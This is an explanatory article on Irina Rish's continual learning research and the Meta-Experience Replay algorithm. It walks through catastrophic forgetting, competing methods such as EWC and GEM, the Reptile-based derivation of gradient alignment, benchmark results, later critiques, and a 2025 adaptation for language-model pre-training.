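# Irina Rish's continual learning research and Meta-Experience Replay

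## Why neural networks forget, and how Rish came to the problem

Irina Rish is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and at Mila, the Quebec AI institute. One of her main subjects is continual learning, also called lifelong learning, which aims to let a neural network keep learning from new data without losing what it learned from older data. The best-known paper from this work, *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases et al., 2018), introduced an algorithm called Meta-Experience Replay (MER). Rish and her six co-authors presented it in 2019 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

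### Learning from a stream

A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as the name of the object in the image. During training, a program computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is, for each example or small batch of examples. It then computes the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would increase the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

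*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) points out that most supervised learning methods treat every example as an independent draw from one fixed probability distribution, and that training often takes several passes over the whole dataset. In practice, engineers shuffle the data, so any few hundred consecutive training steps include examples of every kind, and the weights settle at values that work for all of them.

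In continual learning, examples arrive in a stream, one or a few at a time, and their distribution changes along the way. Riemer and colleagues work with a stream made up of stretches in which the distribution stays the same, and they call each stretch a task. One task might be to recognise handwritten digits tilted by 30 degrees, and the next to recognise digits tilted by 60. Many methods need a label that identifies the current task, but Riemer and colleagues wanted a method that works without one.

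The order of the training data matters a great deal, as an experiment by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato shows. They made 20 tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by rotating the digits by a different angle for each task, with 1,000 training examples per task. After one pass over the shuffled examples from all the tasks, a small network classified 83% of the test images correctly. The same kind of network trained on the tasks one after another classified 53% correctly. Training for five passes instead of one raised accuracy to 89% on the shuffled data, but lowered it to 43% when the network completed all five passes on each task before starting the next.

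### How new training overwrites old

Suppose a network learns task A and then task B. After it learns A, its weights give a low loss on A. The batches then contain only examples of B, so every gradient comes from the loss on B. But both tasks use the same weights. If a weight helps the network detect a pen stroke in A, but shrinking it lowers the loss on B, training will shrink it. The loss on A may then rise sharply. Training no longer measures that loss, so it doesn't correct the weight, and the next update starts from the altered weights.

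Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) explain forgetting this way in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and they also give a reason to think it can be avoided. A large network can solve task A with many different settings of its weights, so there is probably a setting close to the one it found that also solves task B. Ordinary training on B has no particular tendency to reach that setting.

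Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen brought the problem to wide attention in 1989. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a review of the first decade of research, describes one of their experiments. McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got all of them right, then began teaching it the sums that involve a two. Within five rounds of the new training, its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of them right. In the experiments on people that French compares with this one, learning new word pairs also made people forget old ones, but fairly gradually.

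Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks when a network trains on new ones. Researchers knew that new learning would disturb the old, but the scale of the loss surprised them. French attributes it partly to "weight cliffs", places where even a small change in the weights ruins what the network had learned. He traces the root of the problem to the same shared weights that let a network generalise from examples it has seen to ones it has not.

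A collapsed score does not always mean that the network has lost the knowledge, though. French reports that some networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could relearn it very quickly, while in others the damage was more severe. Researchers later compared MER with competing methods on benchmarks that measure only accuracy, which does not distinguish between the two cases.

Freezing a neural network's weights prevents forgetting, but the network then learns nothing new. This conflict between stability, the ability to keep old knowledge, and plasticity, the ability to take in new knowledge, is called the stability-plasticity dilemma, usually with a reference to a 1987 paper by Gail Carpenter and Stephen Grossberg. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues held all weights near their old values with equal force, the network forgot much less of task A but could not learn task B properly. In an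 interview with Davidson (2021), *Irina Rish wants to solve one of AI's biggest challenges*, Rish described both ways to fail, a system that remembers but adapts too slowly and one that adapts well but quickly forgets.

### Three remedies and what they cost

Riemer and colleagues tested MER against two methods, Elastic Weight Consolidation and Gradient Episodic Memory, and built it on a much older one, experience replay.

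Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) makes the important weights harder to move. Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, modelled it on evidence that some synapses in a mouse's brain become less changeable once the animal has learned a skill. After task A, EWC records the value aᵢ of every weight and estimates its importance Fᵢ, roughly how sharply the loss on A would curve upwards if that weight changed. (Formally, Fᵢ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix.) Training on task B then minimises

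L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − aᵢ)²

where L_B is the loss on B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and λ sets how much the old task counts against the new one. The second term acts like a spring on each weight, stiff where the weight mattered to A and slack where it did not. With this penalty, an agent that practised ten Atari games in turn learned to play several of them. Without it, the agent never learned to play more than one.

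EWC stores importance estimates as well as old weights, and Riemer and colleagues note that, with a set of estimates for every task, this takes more additional memory than storing a few examples would. The estimates are also imperfect. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues added noise only where their estimates implied it would do no harm, the agent's game score still fell. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2025), confirmed that EWC forgets far less than plain training but learns new tasks slightly less efficiently. The benefit depends heavily on the setting, however. On the rotated digits, with a single pass over the data, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measured 55% for EWC and 53% for plain training. Kirkpatrick and colleagues allowed at least 20 passes over each task in their digit experiments, which may account for part of the difference.

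Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM) keeps a few examples from every past task and uses them to check each new training step. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato compute the gradient g for the new example, and then a gradient gₖ for the stored examples of each earlier task k. If the dot product of g and gₖ is zero or positive, a small training step on the new example should not raise the loss on task k. If it is negative for any earlier task, GEM replaces g with the nearest vector whose dot product with every gₖ is at least zero. Performance on old tasks can still improve, since the rule only forbids increases in their loss. On the rotated digits, GEM reached 86% accuracy after one pass, a little better than the same network trained on shuffled data.

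GEM takes much more computation than plain training because each step requires a separate gradient for every past task. On the rotated digits, it took 135 seconds, compared with 11 for plain training and 169 for EWC. Its accuracy also depends on how many examples it can store. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, its accuracy was 65% with 5,120 stored examples and 49% with 200. Riemer and colleagues have a more basic objection, which is that GEM works out each correction from scratch, so repairing conflicts between new and old examples teaches the network nothing general about how to avoid later ones.

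Experience replay is the oldest and simplest of the three methods. The learner keeps some past examples in a store, called the replay buffer, and mixes a few of them into the training on each new example. Old tasks then contribute to every gradient again, which partly restores the shuffling that is lost when examples arrive in a stream. French lists several groups that had tried this by the mid-1990s under the name rehearsal. They used various rules for choosing the old examples, and all of them found less forgetting. Anthony Robins reduced forgetting without storing any data. He fed random inputs into a trained network, recorded the outputs, and rehearsed these pairs alongside the new material, though real examples worked better.

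Kirkpatrick and colleagues thought replay impractical for a large number of tasks because, in their setting, the stored data would have to grow in proportion to the number of tasks (they did use replay within each Atari game). A small buffer of fixed size avoids this growth, but the network then sees the same few examples repeatedly and can fit them too closely. Riemer and colleagues also argue that replay makes the stream look more like a fixed distribution but does nothing to shape the weights so that future examples will disturb them less. MER adds this aim by combining replay with meta-learning, which trains a model to learn better later.

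### Rish's route to the problem

Rish came to the problem of forgetting through brain research. She spent many years at IBM Research, first in a machine-learning group and then in the computational biology department, where she applied statistics and machine learning to brain images. She later moved to IBM's AI department. In *BI 123 Irina Rish* (2021), an episode of the neuroscience and AI podcast Brain Inspired, she said that her focus in her last couple of years there was a joint project of IBM and MIT that looked to neuroscience for ways to improve AI. She thinks AI doesn't have to copy the brain, just as aeroplanes don't have to flap their wings to fly, and that the open question is which of the brain's properties any intelligent system would need. Gradual forgetting is an obvious candidate, since brains have it and ordinary networks do not.

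Rish joined the Université de Montréal in 2019, according to her official Mila biography, *Irina Rish*. The following year she received a Canada Excellence Research Chair in Autonomous AI, which Davidson puts at $34 million.

Rish's interest in changing data long predates MER. At a neuroscience meeting in 2011, she and her co-workers presented a poster on a learning method that adds and removes units as its input changes. Garg, Rish and colleagues (2017) later published a full version in *Neurogenesis-Inspired Dictionary Learning*. Dictionary learning represents each input as a combination of a few elements from a learned set, the dictionary. The usual online version fixes the size of that set in advance, which causes problems when a new kind of data appears. Garg and colleagues drew on the birth of new neurons in the adult hippocampus. Their method checks how closely the dictionary can reproduce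 each new batch of data. If the match falls below a threshold, it adds random new elements, and it adds more when the match is worse. A penalty also removes elements that contribute little. On images and text whose distribution changed over time, this method could represent the data considerably better than a dictionary of fixed size. However, the gains depended on certain conditions, including that each element connect to only a few inputs. The model is also much simpler than a deep network, since it corresponds to a single hidden layer of linear units.

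A workshop paper from 2018 is closer to MER in both subject and authorship. In *Continual Learning with Self-Organizing Maps*, Bashivan, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019), including Rish and Riemer, argued that replay buffers become enormous in realistic problems, and tried to do without one. They placed a self-organising map beside an ordinary network. Each node of the map holds a typical input, and the nodes most similar to the current image determine which hidden units stay active. Similar tasks therefore share units, while dissimilar tasks mostly use different ones. After 20 tasks the system scored 79% on rotated digits, compared with 93% for GEM with 5,120 stored examples and 72% for GEM with 320.

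That is a respectable result for a method without a buffer, but the researchers had first trained the map on unlabelled images from all 20 tasks, so it had already seen data that would not yet have arrived in a true stream. When they trained the map beforehand on ordinary upright digits only, the score dropped to 59%, below the 64% of a plain network with no protection against forgetting.

The MER paper instead allowed for a buffer, as long as it could be small. Of its seven authors, Ignacio Cases was at Stanford and Robert Ajemian was at MIT. The other five, Rish, Matthew Riemer, Miao Liu, Gerald Tesauro and Yuhai Tu, worked at IBM Research. Riemer, Ajemian, Rish and Tu had also co-written the paper on self-organising maps.

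## How Meta-Experience Replay works

MER starts from the dot product of two gradients, the same quantity that GEM checks at each training step. For two examples, each gradient is that of one example's loss at the network's current weights, and the dot product is the sum of the gradients' weight-by-weight products. Riemer and colleagues call it transfer when the dot product is positive and interference when it is negative. A small training step of size α on example i changes the loss on example j by roughly −α gᵢ·gⱼ, where gᵢ and gⱼ are the two gradients.

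### An example with two weights

A linear model with two weights can show the effect. Its prediction is the sum of two inputs, each multiplied by its own weight, and its loss is half the squared error. The weights start at (0, 0) and the step size is 0.1. The model trains on the input (1, 0) with a target of 1. It predicts 0, so the gradient is (−1, 0), and the step moves the weights to (0.1, 0). The table shows how this step affects three other examples that might come next.

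| Other example | Gradient at (0, 0) | Dot product | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 1), target 1 | (−1, −1) | +1 | 0.5 | 0.405 |
| Input (1, 1), target −1 | (1, 1) | −1 | 0.5 | 0.605 |
| Input (0, 1), target 1 | (0, −1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The formula predicts changes of −0.1 and +0.1 for the input (1, 1), and the actual changes are −0.095 and +0.105. The difference comes from the curvature of the loss, which the formula leaves out.

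The input (0, 1) uses only the second weight, which the step didn't change, so its loss stays the same. If a network used separate weights for every example, learning one example could neither hurt nor help its performance on another. Sharing all the weights creates the most potential for both. The better arrangement depends on how the examples relate to each other, and Riemer and colleagues want the network to learn when to share weights.

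Earlier methods built around the stability-plasticity dilemma, such as EWC and GEM, try only to protect old memories from new data, mostly by reducing weight sharing between the two, explicitly or implicitly. Riemer and colleagues object that the network still has more to learn, and that reducing sharing now may leave less to transfer to later examples. They want gradients to align between any two examples, including future ones, whichever comes first. The dot product suits this aim because it is the same in either order. If the two-weight model trained on (1, 1) with target 1 first, the loss on (1, 0) would also fall from 0.5 to 0.405.

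MER cannot compute gradients for examples that have not arrived, so it aligns the gradients of past examples and relies on that alignment carrying over to new ones. Riemer and colleagues accept that the benefit depends on how well the alignment generalises. This seems reasonably likely to work when new tasks resemble old ones, as with digits rotated to a new angle, and less likely when they do not.

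### The ideal objective and its two obstacles

Ideally, training would find the weights that minimise the average, over random pairs of examples i and j, of

L(i) + L(j) − α gᵢ·gⱼ

where L(i) and L(j) are the losses on the two examples, and α sets how much alignment counts relative to accuracy. Two weight settings with equally low losses would no longer be equally good. The better one would be the one at which a step on either example does more to help the other.

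The pairs should come from all the data, but a stream supplies only the current task. MER therefore uses a replay buffer, which it fills by reservoir sampling. Following the slope of the dot product also requires the second derivatives of the loss, which describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. These take a lot of computation for a large network, so MER avoids them by using a meta-learning method called Reptile.

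### Reservoir sampling

Reservoir sampling is a rule for filling a buffer of fixed size so that every example seen so far is equally likely to be in it. Every new example goes in until the buffer is full. Suppose the buffer holds 200 examples and 1,000 have been seen. The next example enters with probability 200/1,001 and, if it enters, replaces a stored example at random. Each older example was in the buffer with probability 200/1,000, and if it was there, it stays with probability 1,000/1,001. Multiplying these gives 200/1,001, the same probability as for the new example.

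The rule does not require knowing in advance how long the stream will be or where tasks begin and end. After 20 tasks of 1,000 examples each, a buffer of 200 holds about ten examples from each task. For digits, that is roughly one example of each numeral at each angle. A sample this small can represent the past data only to the extent that it captures their variety.

MER always trains on the current example along with the stored ones, because the current example may never enter the buffer and MER might have no later chance to learn from it.

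### How Reptile aligns gradients without second derivatives

Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, introduced Reptile for a different purpose, to find starting weights from which a network could learn a new task from only a few examples. Reptile picks a task, takes several ordinary training steps on it, and moves the starting weights part of the way towards the weights those steps produced. It then repeats this with another task.

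One demonstration of Reptile uses sine waves of random height and phase. Each wave is a task in which the network must predict the rest of the wave from a few points. The waves average to zero at every point, so ordinary training on all of them only teaches the network to output zero. Reptile's starting weights also give an output of about zero, but after 32 training steps on ten points, the network follows the wave closely. Two sets of weights can therefore give almost the same outputs but differ greatly in how well the next few training steps will go.

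An earlier method, MAML, improves the starting weights by differentiating through the whole sequence of training steps, which requires second derivatives. OpenAI's *Reptile* (2018) explains that Reptile runs the steps in the usual way, without differentiating through them. With a single step per task, Reptile would be the same as ordinary training on a mixture of all the tasks, so any difference must come from taking several steps in a row on each task.

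Two steps are enough to see where the effect comes from. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two examples at the starting weights, and let H₂ be the Hessian of the second example's loss, that is, its table of second derivatives. A training step on the first example moves the weights by −αg₁, where α is now the step size. By the time the program computes the gradient of the second example, the weights have moved, and the gradient has become approximately

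g₂ − αH₂g₁

Together, the two steps move the weights by −α times

g₁ + g₂ − αH₂g₁

The two-weight model makes this easy to check. For the input (1, 1) with target 1, every entry of H₂ is 1, so H₂g₁ is (−1, −1), and the formula changes the second gradient from (−1, −1) to (−0.9, −0.9). Calculating the gradient directly gives the same result, since after the step on the first example the model predicts 0.1 and its error is −0.9. The match is exact because this model's loss is quadratic. For a neural network, the formula is an approximation, and its error grows with the square of the step size.

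If the two examples come in random order, the extra term is H₂g₁ half of the time and H₁g₂ the other half. Its average is ½(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂), which by the product rule is half the gradient of g₁·g₂. On average, then, the two steps follow the slope of

L₁ + L₂ − (α/2) g₁·g₂

This has the same form as the ideal objective, and the program never had to compute a Hessian. The second derivatives enter because the program computes the second gradient at slightly different weights from the first. (Riemer and colleagues print α where this derivation gives α/2, which changes only the strength of the term.)

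The argument assumes that examples are processed in random order, which a stream does not provide. Reservoir sampling also helps here because random draws from the buffer make the order largely arbitrary. Nichol and colleagues derived their result for batches from a single task, but MER draws examples from all past tasks, so its alignment term also covers pairs of gradients from different tasks.

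The two-weight model also shows a weakness of using the dot product as a target. In a linear model, the input fixes the line along which each gradient lies. For the pair with matching targets, the dot product can therefore grow only if the prediction errors grow, so the extra term only slows the fitting a little. In a network with hidden layers, the weights also shape the features that reach later layers, so training can change the directions of the gradients too. Even then, the dot product can increase because the gradients get longer, not only because they align better.

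Longer runs of steps strengthen the effect, because every pair of steps contributes an alignment term. According to Nichol and colleagues, the weight of alignment relative to the ordinary gradient rises in proportion to the step size and, for long runs, nearly in proportion to the number of steps. This is why MER trains on one example at a time. Dividing 100 examples from the buffer into four batches of 25 would give six pairs of steps, while training on them one at a time gives 4,950. Riemer and colleagues found that single examples consistently worked better than batches.

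### The algorithm step by step

MER starts with an empty buffer. For each new example in the stream, the main version, Algorithm 1, proceeds as follows:

1. Build s batches, each made up of the new example and k − 1 random examples from the buffer.
2. Save a copy of the current weights, θ_A.
3. Take the first batch, save another copy of the weights, θ_W, and make k training steps of size α, one for each example in the batch.
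4. Replace the resulting weights θ with θ_W + β(θ − θ_W), which keeps only a fraction β of the movement. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each remaining batch, starting from the weights that the previous batch left.
5. After the last batch, replace θ with θ_A + γ(θ − θ_A), which does the same for the movement over all s batches.
6. Apply the reservoir sampling rule to decide whether the new example enters the buffer.

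The next table gives the settings that worked best on two of the benchmarks, with 5,120 stored examples in each case. Omniglot is a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets.

| Symbol | Role | Rotated digits | Omniglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | Batches per new example | 10 | 5 |
| k | Examples per batch, including the new one | 101 | 26 |
| α | Size of each training step | 0.03 | 0.01 |
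| β | Fraction of the movement kept after each batch | 0.03 | 1 |
| γ | Fraction of the movement kept after all batches | 1 | 1 |

Each new rotated digit therefore triggers 1,010 training steps, ten of them on the digit itself. The example command that Riemer and colleagues published with their code uses the same five settings.

Setting β to 1 makes step 4 do nothing, because the weights stay where the training steps left them. Setting γ to 1 likewise makes step 5 do nothing. With both set to 1, Algorithm 1, as Riemer and colleagues print it, reduces to plain gradient descent on replayed data, one example at a time. An alignment term still remains, because it comes from the sequence of small steps. OpenAI made a related point when it suggested that the analysis of Reptile might help explain why ordinary stochastic gradient descent generalises well.

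Riemer and colleagues used this special case. They kept γ at 1 in all their experiments with Algorithm 1, and on Omniglot the best β was also 1. Going by the printed algorithm, interpolation therefore cannot explain any advantage that MER has on that benchmark. (The released code covers only the digit benchmarks and would need extending to run Omniglot.) On Omniglot, MER differs from their baseline, ordinary experience replay, in the number and size of its updates. The baseline computes one gradient for a whole batch and takes a single step per new example. Each example's gradient within that batch is computed at the same weights, so no alignment term arises.

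When β is below 1, it controls how strong the alignment is for a given amount of progress. It shrinks the ordinary movement and the alignment term by the same factor, which allows larger steps within the batch, and these increase alignment. In the two-weight model, two steps of 0.1 lead to the weights (0.19, 0.09), and keeping half of that movement gives (0.095, 0.045). Two steps of 0.05 without interpolation lead to (0.0975, 0.0475). If both gradients were computed at the starting weights, two steps of 0.05 would lead to (0.1, 0.05). The interpolated weights are twice as far from that point as the uninterpolated ones, so the alignment term is twice as strong.

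A small β also reduces the influence of pairs of examples from different batches. Riemer and colleagues derive a weight of α for pairs within a batch and αβ for pairs across batches. They suggest that a small β helps because the network's parameters change too much between batches for the cross-batch terms to be reliable. For two batches of two examples, they derive six alignment terms in their appendix, one for every pair. The objective in their main text, if taken literally, includes only one of the six, so the appendix describes the algorithm more accurately.

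Both formulas have limits. Nichol and colleagues warn that their approximation holds only when the step size times the number of steps is small, but for the rotated digits this product is about 3 within a single batch. The derivation gives a reason to expect the gradients to align, but measurements are needed to show whether they do under such settings.

Riemer and colleagues also describe two simpler versions with a single interpolation governed by γ. Algorithm 6 uses one long batch containing s copies of the new example and s(k − 1) stored examples. Algorithm 1 approximates the same objective when β = 1. But in the experiments with Algorithm 6, they set s to 1, so the new example appeared once and got no extra weight.

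Algorithm 7 saves most of the computation. It draws k − 1 stored examples, places the new example at a random point among them, and takes one step of size sα on the new example instead of s steps of size α. The two methods give similar results only when the steps are small. In the two-weight model, ten steps of 0.1 on the input (1, 0) raise the prediction from 0 to 0.65, while one step of 1.0 raises it to the target of 1.

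### The 2025 version for language models

*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), by researchers at Mila, IBM Research, Fujitsu Research and elsewhere, adapts MER to continual pre-training, which trains a pre-trained language model further on a large new body of text. The researchers used 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for each new language. A thousand updates per new example would be impractical at this scale, so they dropped the repeated batches and the one-example steps but kept the replay and a single interpolation.

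Each training batch contains a fixed share r of stored text, either 25% or 50%, and the rest is new text. If the program drew evenly from everything seen so far, new text would make up less and less of each batch as the store grew. A fixed share also makes the computation per new token predictable. With 25% replay it is 1.33 times that of training without replay, and with 50% it is twice as much.

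The researchers store the buffer on disk, where space is cheap, so it can hold practically all the earlier text. Reservoir sampling keeps every example as long as the buffer has room. Reading from disk is slow, so a background process loads randomly chosen files into memory before they are needed for training.

After every K = 500 batches, the program interpolates between the current weights θ and the weights θ_old from 500 batches earlier:

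θ ← θ_old + ε(θ − θ_old), with ε = 0.1

The rule keeps a tenth of the distance that the weights moved over those 500 batches. The paper uses α for the replay share and k for the number of batches, but both letters have different meanings in Algorithm 1. The rule adds about three arithmetic operations per weight every 500 batches, which is negligible compared with the training itself. Optimisation researchers also know it as Lookahead.

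The link to gradient alignment is looser than in 2019. Each update uses a gradient averaged over a batch of 4,096 sequences, so any alignment is between whole batches rather than single examples. The optimiser, AdamW, rescales the gradient separately for each weight, whereas the two-step derivation assumes plain gradient descent. The researchers chose a large K to strengthen the alignment effect, but taking more steps also makes the approximation that predicts the effect less reliable. They measured losses and accuracy but not gradient dot products, so alignment in language models is still inferred from the theory.

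## What the tests of Meta-Experience Replay showed

Riemer and colleagues ran most of their 2019 tests on handwritten digits. One benchmark was the 20 tasks of rotated digits from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato. The other was the same size, but each task scrambled the pixels in its own fixed order, so the images in different tasks had little in common. The network had two hidden layers of 100 units. Each method's buffer could hold 5,120 examples (about a quarter of the training data), 500 or 200 (1%).

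The main measure was retained accuracy, the average accuracy over all tasks after training on the last one. Riemer and colleagues also recorded learning accuracy, which is the average accuracy on each task just after the network learned it, and how far accuracy then rose or fell by the end of training.

### Where the gain on digits came from

MER retained more accuracy than GEM at every buffer size. On rotated digits, it led by 2 percentage points with 5,120 stored examples and by 10 with 200. The two methods differ in several ways, but results for intermediate methods help to separate the causes of this lead. The table gives retained accuracy in per cent.

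| Method | Rotated, 5,120 stored | Rotated, 500 | Rotated, 200 | Permuted, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 87.58 | 74.88 | 67.38 | 55.42 |
| GEM with reservoir sampling | 87.16 | 77.26 | 69.00 | 68.90 |
| Plain replay | 87.82 | 77.82 | 70.72 | 69.52 |
| MER, one batch per new example (Algorithm 6) | 88.94 | 79.38 | 73.74 | 70.30 |
| MER, several batches per new example (Algorithm 1) | 89.56 | 82.08 | 77.42 | 73.46 |

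With 200 stored examples of rotated digits, plain replay accounts for 3.3 points of MER's lead over GEM. Algorithm 6, which takes one step per example and then interpolates, adds another 3.0, and the repeated batches of Algorithm 1 add 3.7. On permuted digits, MER leads GEM by 18 points, but 13.5 of them disappear when GEM fills its buffer by reservoir sampling instead of keeping the most recent examples. Algorithm 6 beats plain replay there by only 0.8 points, less than the typical variation between runs.

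With 200 stored examples, Algorithm 1 worked best when it trained on each new example five times (rotated digits) or ten times (permuted digits), drawing new stored examples each time. Plain replay took one step per new example, and Riemer and colleagues did not test a version with as many steps as MER, so some of the last few points may come from more training rather than better-aligned gradients. They did try replay with two adaptive optimisers, Adam and RMSProp, but neither closed the gap.

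With the smallest buffer, MER did better than GEM on rotated digits because it forgot less. Its learning accuracy was slightly lower, 83.0% against 85.4%, but it lost only 5.6 points by the end of training, while GEM lost 18.0. A simpler method, a network with a separate input layer for each task, did better than both in this case. It retained 80.0% with no stored examples, but unlike MER, it needs a label for the current task.

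A harder version of the permuted benchmark has 100 tasks with 200 examples each. With 500 stored examples, MER retained 47.4% accuracy and plain replay retained 44.1%. GEM retained 32.1%, about the same as a network with no protection against forgetting.

Riemer and colleagues also tested whether MER changes the gradients as their theory predicts. For each new example, they computed the dot products of its gradient with the gradients of five random examples the network had already seen. On rotated digits, the average was −1.652 for plain replay and +0.017 for MER. On permuted digits, the averages were −0.569 and +0.042. A step on a new example therefore tended to raise the loss on old ones under plain replay, and had almost no average effect on them under MER. This is good evidence that MER reduces interference, but the measurements show very little transfer. A dot product can also be close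 to zero because the gradients are short, and the paper does not give the angles between them. The measurements come from Algorithm 6, which was not the most accurate version of MER.

### Omniglot and two games

The paper's widest gap between MER and the other methods is on Omniglot, where each of the 50 alphabets is a task and the characters within it arrive one after another. The network had a separate output layer for each alphabet, so this test did use task labels. With 5,120 stored examples, MER retained 75.2%, GEM 18.0% and EWC 4.6%.

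GEM scored low mainly because it barely learned the characters, with a learning accuracy of only 3.9%, rather than because it forgot them. A buffer of recent examples suits this benchmark badly because the data change within each task, and GEM's calculation of corrected gradients also failed under many settings. Riemer and colleagues could not get GEM to train reliably with 500 stored examples, while MER's retained accuracy with the same number was 32.1%.

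The paper gives no result for plain replay on Omniglot, so it doesn't show how much MER adds there. MER's best setting on this benchmark (β = γ = 1) used no interpolation, so reservoir sampling and a long run of small steps might explain most of the gap.

The game experiments are more informative about interpolation because they used it (γ was 0.3). Riemer and colleagues used DQN, a standard method in which a network learns to estimate the future score of each possible move. In Catcher, the player moves a basket to catch falling pellets, which sped up five times during training. In Flappy Bird, the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes, and the gaps narrowed five times. With ordinary replay, the Catcher agent got worse at catching the slow pellets it had started with, but with MER it forgot little or nothing. The results in Flappy Bird were similar.

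Reservoir sampling does not explain this result, because the ordinary agent did worse with it than with its usual buffer of recent experience. However, the tests used only five random seeds for Catcher and three for Flappy Bird. Each new stage was also a harder version of the one before, so practice on later stages should help with earlier ones.

### Tuning and luck

MER has more settings to tune than its competitors. For the digit and Omniglot tests, Riemer and colleagues list values that give 300 combinations for MER's Algorithm 1, compared with 48 for plain replay and 28 for GEM. A wider search is more likely to select a run that did well by luck.

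To check whether MER's lead came from a lucky choice of run, the researchers reran the best settings on other machines with 25 new random seeds. With 200 stored examples of rotated digits, MER averaged 77.4%, plain replay 70.8% and GEM 67.5%, almost exactly as before, so luck in the choice of run can't explain the lead. But the rerun kept each method's settings, so it doesn't show how much plain replay would gain from an equally wide search for settings, especially one that included repeated batches.

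### Too slow for larger problems

Later researchers objected more to MER's running time than to its accuracy. Gupta, Yadav and Paull (2020), in *La-MAML*, called it "prohibitively slow". They attributed this to MER's objective of aligning gradients equally between all pairs of tasks. As tasks accumulate, the current example makes up a smaller share of the data, so MER has to process it many times.

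La-MAML aligns the gradients of the current task with those of the tasks so far, but doesn't align the old tasks' gradients with each other. It also learns a separate step size for each weight, which grows when the new and old gradients agree and shrinks when they conflict. On rotated digits with 200 stored examples, La-MAML matched MER's 77.42% accuracy in about a fifth of the time.

Gupta and colleagues took the MER figures for digits from the 2019 paper but ran MER themselves on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-100, with 20 tasks of five categories each and 200 stored examples, plain replay retained 47.9%, MER 51.4% and La-MAML 61.2%. On TinyImageNet, with 40 tasks and 400 stored examples, the figures were 39.4%, 44.9% and 52.6%. These tests are fairer to plain replay than the 2019 digit tests because they allowed it, like MER, up to ten updates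 on each new example. MER still beat plain replay by 3.5 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 5.5 on TinyImageNet.

However, replay could also be improved without gradient alignment. Gupta and colleagues added only La-MAML's learned step sizes to plain replay, without the rest of the method. This version reached 56.1% on CIFAR-100, well above MER, and matched MER on TinyImageNet.

They also measured the angle between new and replayed gradients, which the 2019 paper did not do. For a simpler version of their method, the average cosine on CIFAR-100 was about 0.018, on a scale from −1 to 1. That was roughly ten times the value for plain replay, but the gradients were still almost perpendicular. They did not report a figure for MER, but the result fits the dot products from 2019, which also suggest that these methods remove interference more than they create transfer.

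Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, left MER out of their main comparison because it took 300 hours on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Their own method took about two and a half hours. That method stores the network's outputs with each saved example and later trains the network to reproduce them.

They did test MER on ordinary upright digits, where each of five tasks introduces two new numerals and the network must tell all ten apart at the end. With 200 stored examples, plain replay scored 80.4%, MER 81.5% and the better version of their own method 85.6%. With the larger buffers, MER beat plain replay by one or two points. When the network received a task label and only had to choose between two numerals, both replay methods scored 98% or more, and neither was consistently better.

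Buzzega and colleagues also criticised the limit of 1,000 examples per task in the earlier digit tests, because it favours methods that learn a lot from little data, which is not the same as preventing forgetting. With more data per task, plain replay retained 85.0% accuracy on rotated digits from a buffer of 200, compared with 70.7% in the 2019 test. That leaves MER much less room to improve on plain replay, though they did not run MER in this setting.

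Such differences in set-up make scores from separate papers hard to compare, even for specialists. In a review of La-MAML on the NeurIPS conference website (2020), a reviewer asked why MER scored 73.46% on permuted digits in that paper but 85.50% in the original MER paper. The first score came from a buffer of 200 examples and the second from a buffer of 5,120.

Javed and White (2019), in *Meta-Learning Representations for Continual Learning*, trained part of the network in advance on a separate dataset so that later learning would cause less interference. MER doesn't need this step. Cetin, Carta and Celiktutan (2023), in *A Simple Recipe to Meta-Learn Forward and Backward Transfer*, wrote that many popular meta-learning methods for continual learning are unstable, require a lot of computation and add settings to tune. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Continual Learning Revisited*,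 linked gradient-aligning methods to penalties such as EWC's. Those penalties use an estimate of the loss's second derivatives that stays fixed during training, while gradient-aligning methods implicitly keep such an estimate up to date. Their own variant beat competing methods on three datasets.

### Language models in 2025

*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* used a simplified version of MER that removed most of the extra computation, which made much larger tests possible. The researchers trained models based on the Llama design, with 99 million, 560 million, 1 billion and 6 billion parameters. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of French and then of German. For comparison, other models trained on all three languages mixed together from the start.

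The next table gives the average loss on the three languages at the end of training (lower is better). "Interpolation" is the step that pulls the weights back every 500 batches, and MER combines it with replay.

| Training | 99M | 560M | 1B | 6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 3.23 | 2.90 | 2.50 | 1.47 |
| Interpolation only | 2.95 | 2.78 | 2.37 | 1.33 |
| 25% replay | 2.86 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 1.08 |
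| 25% replay and interpolation | 2.80 | 2.35 | 2.18 | 0.91 |
| 50% replay | 2.65 | 2.29 | 2.08 | 0.97 |
| 50% replay and interpolation | 2.48 | 1.90 | 1.99 | 0.86 |

(For the 560M model with 50% replay and interpolation, the researchers print an average of 2.24, but their losses for the three languages average 1.90.)

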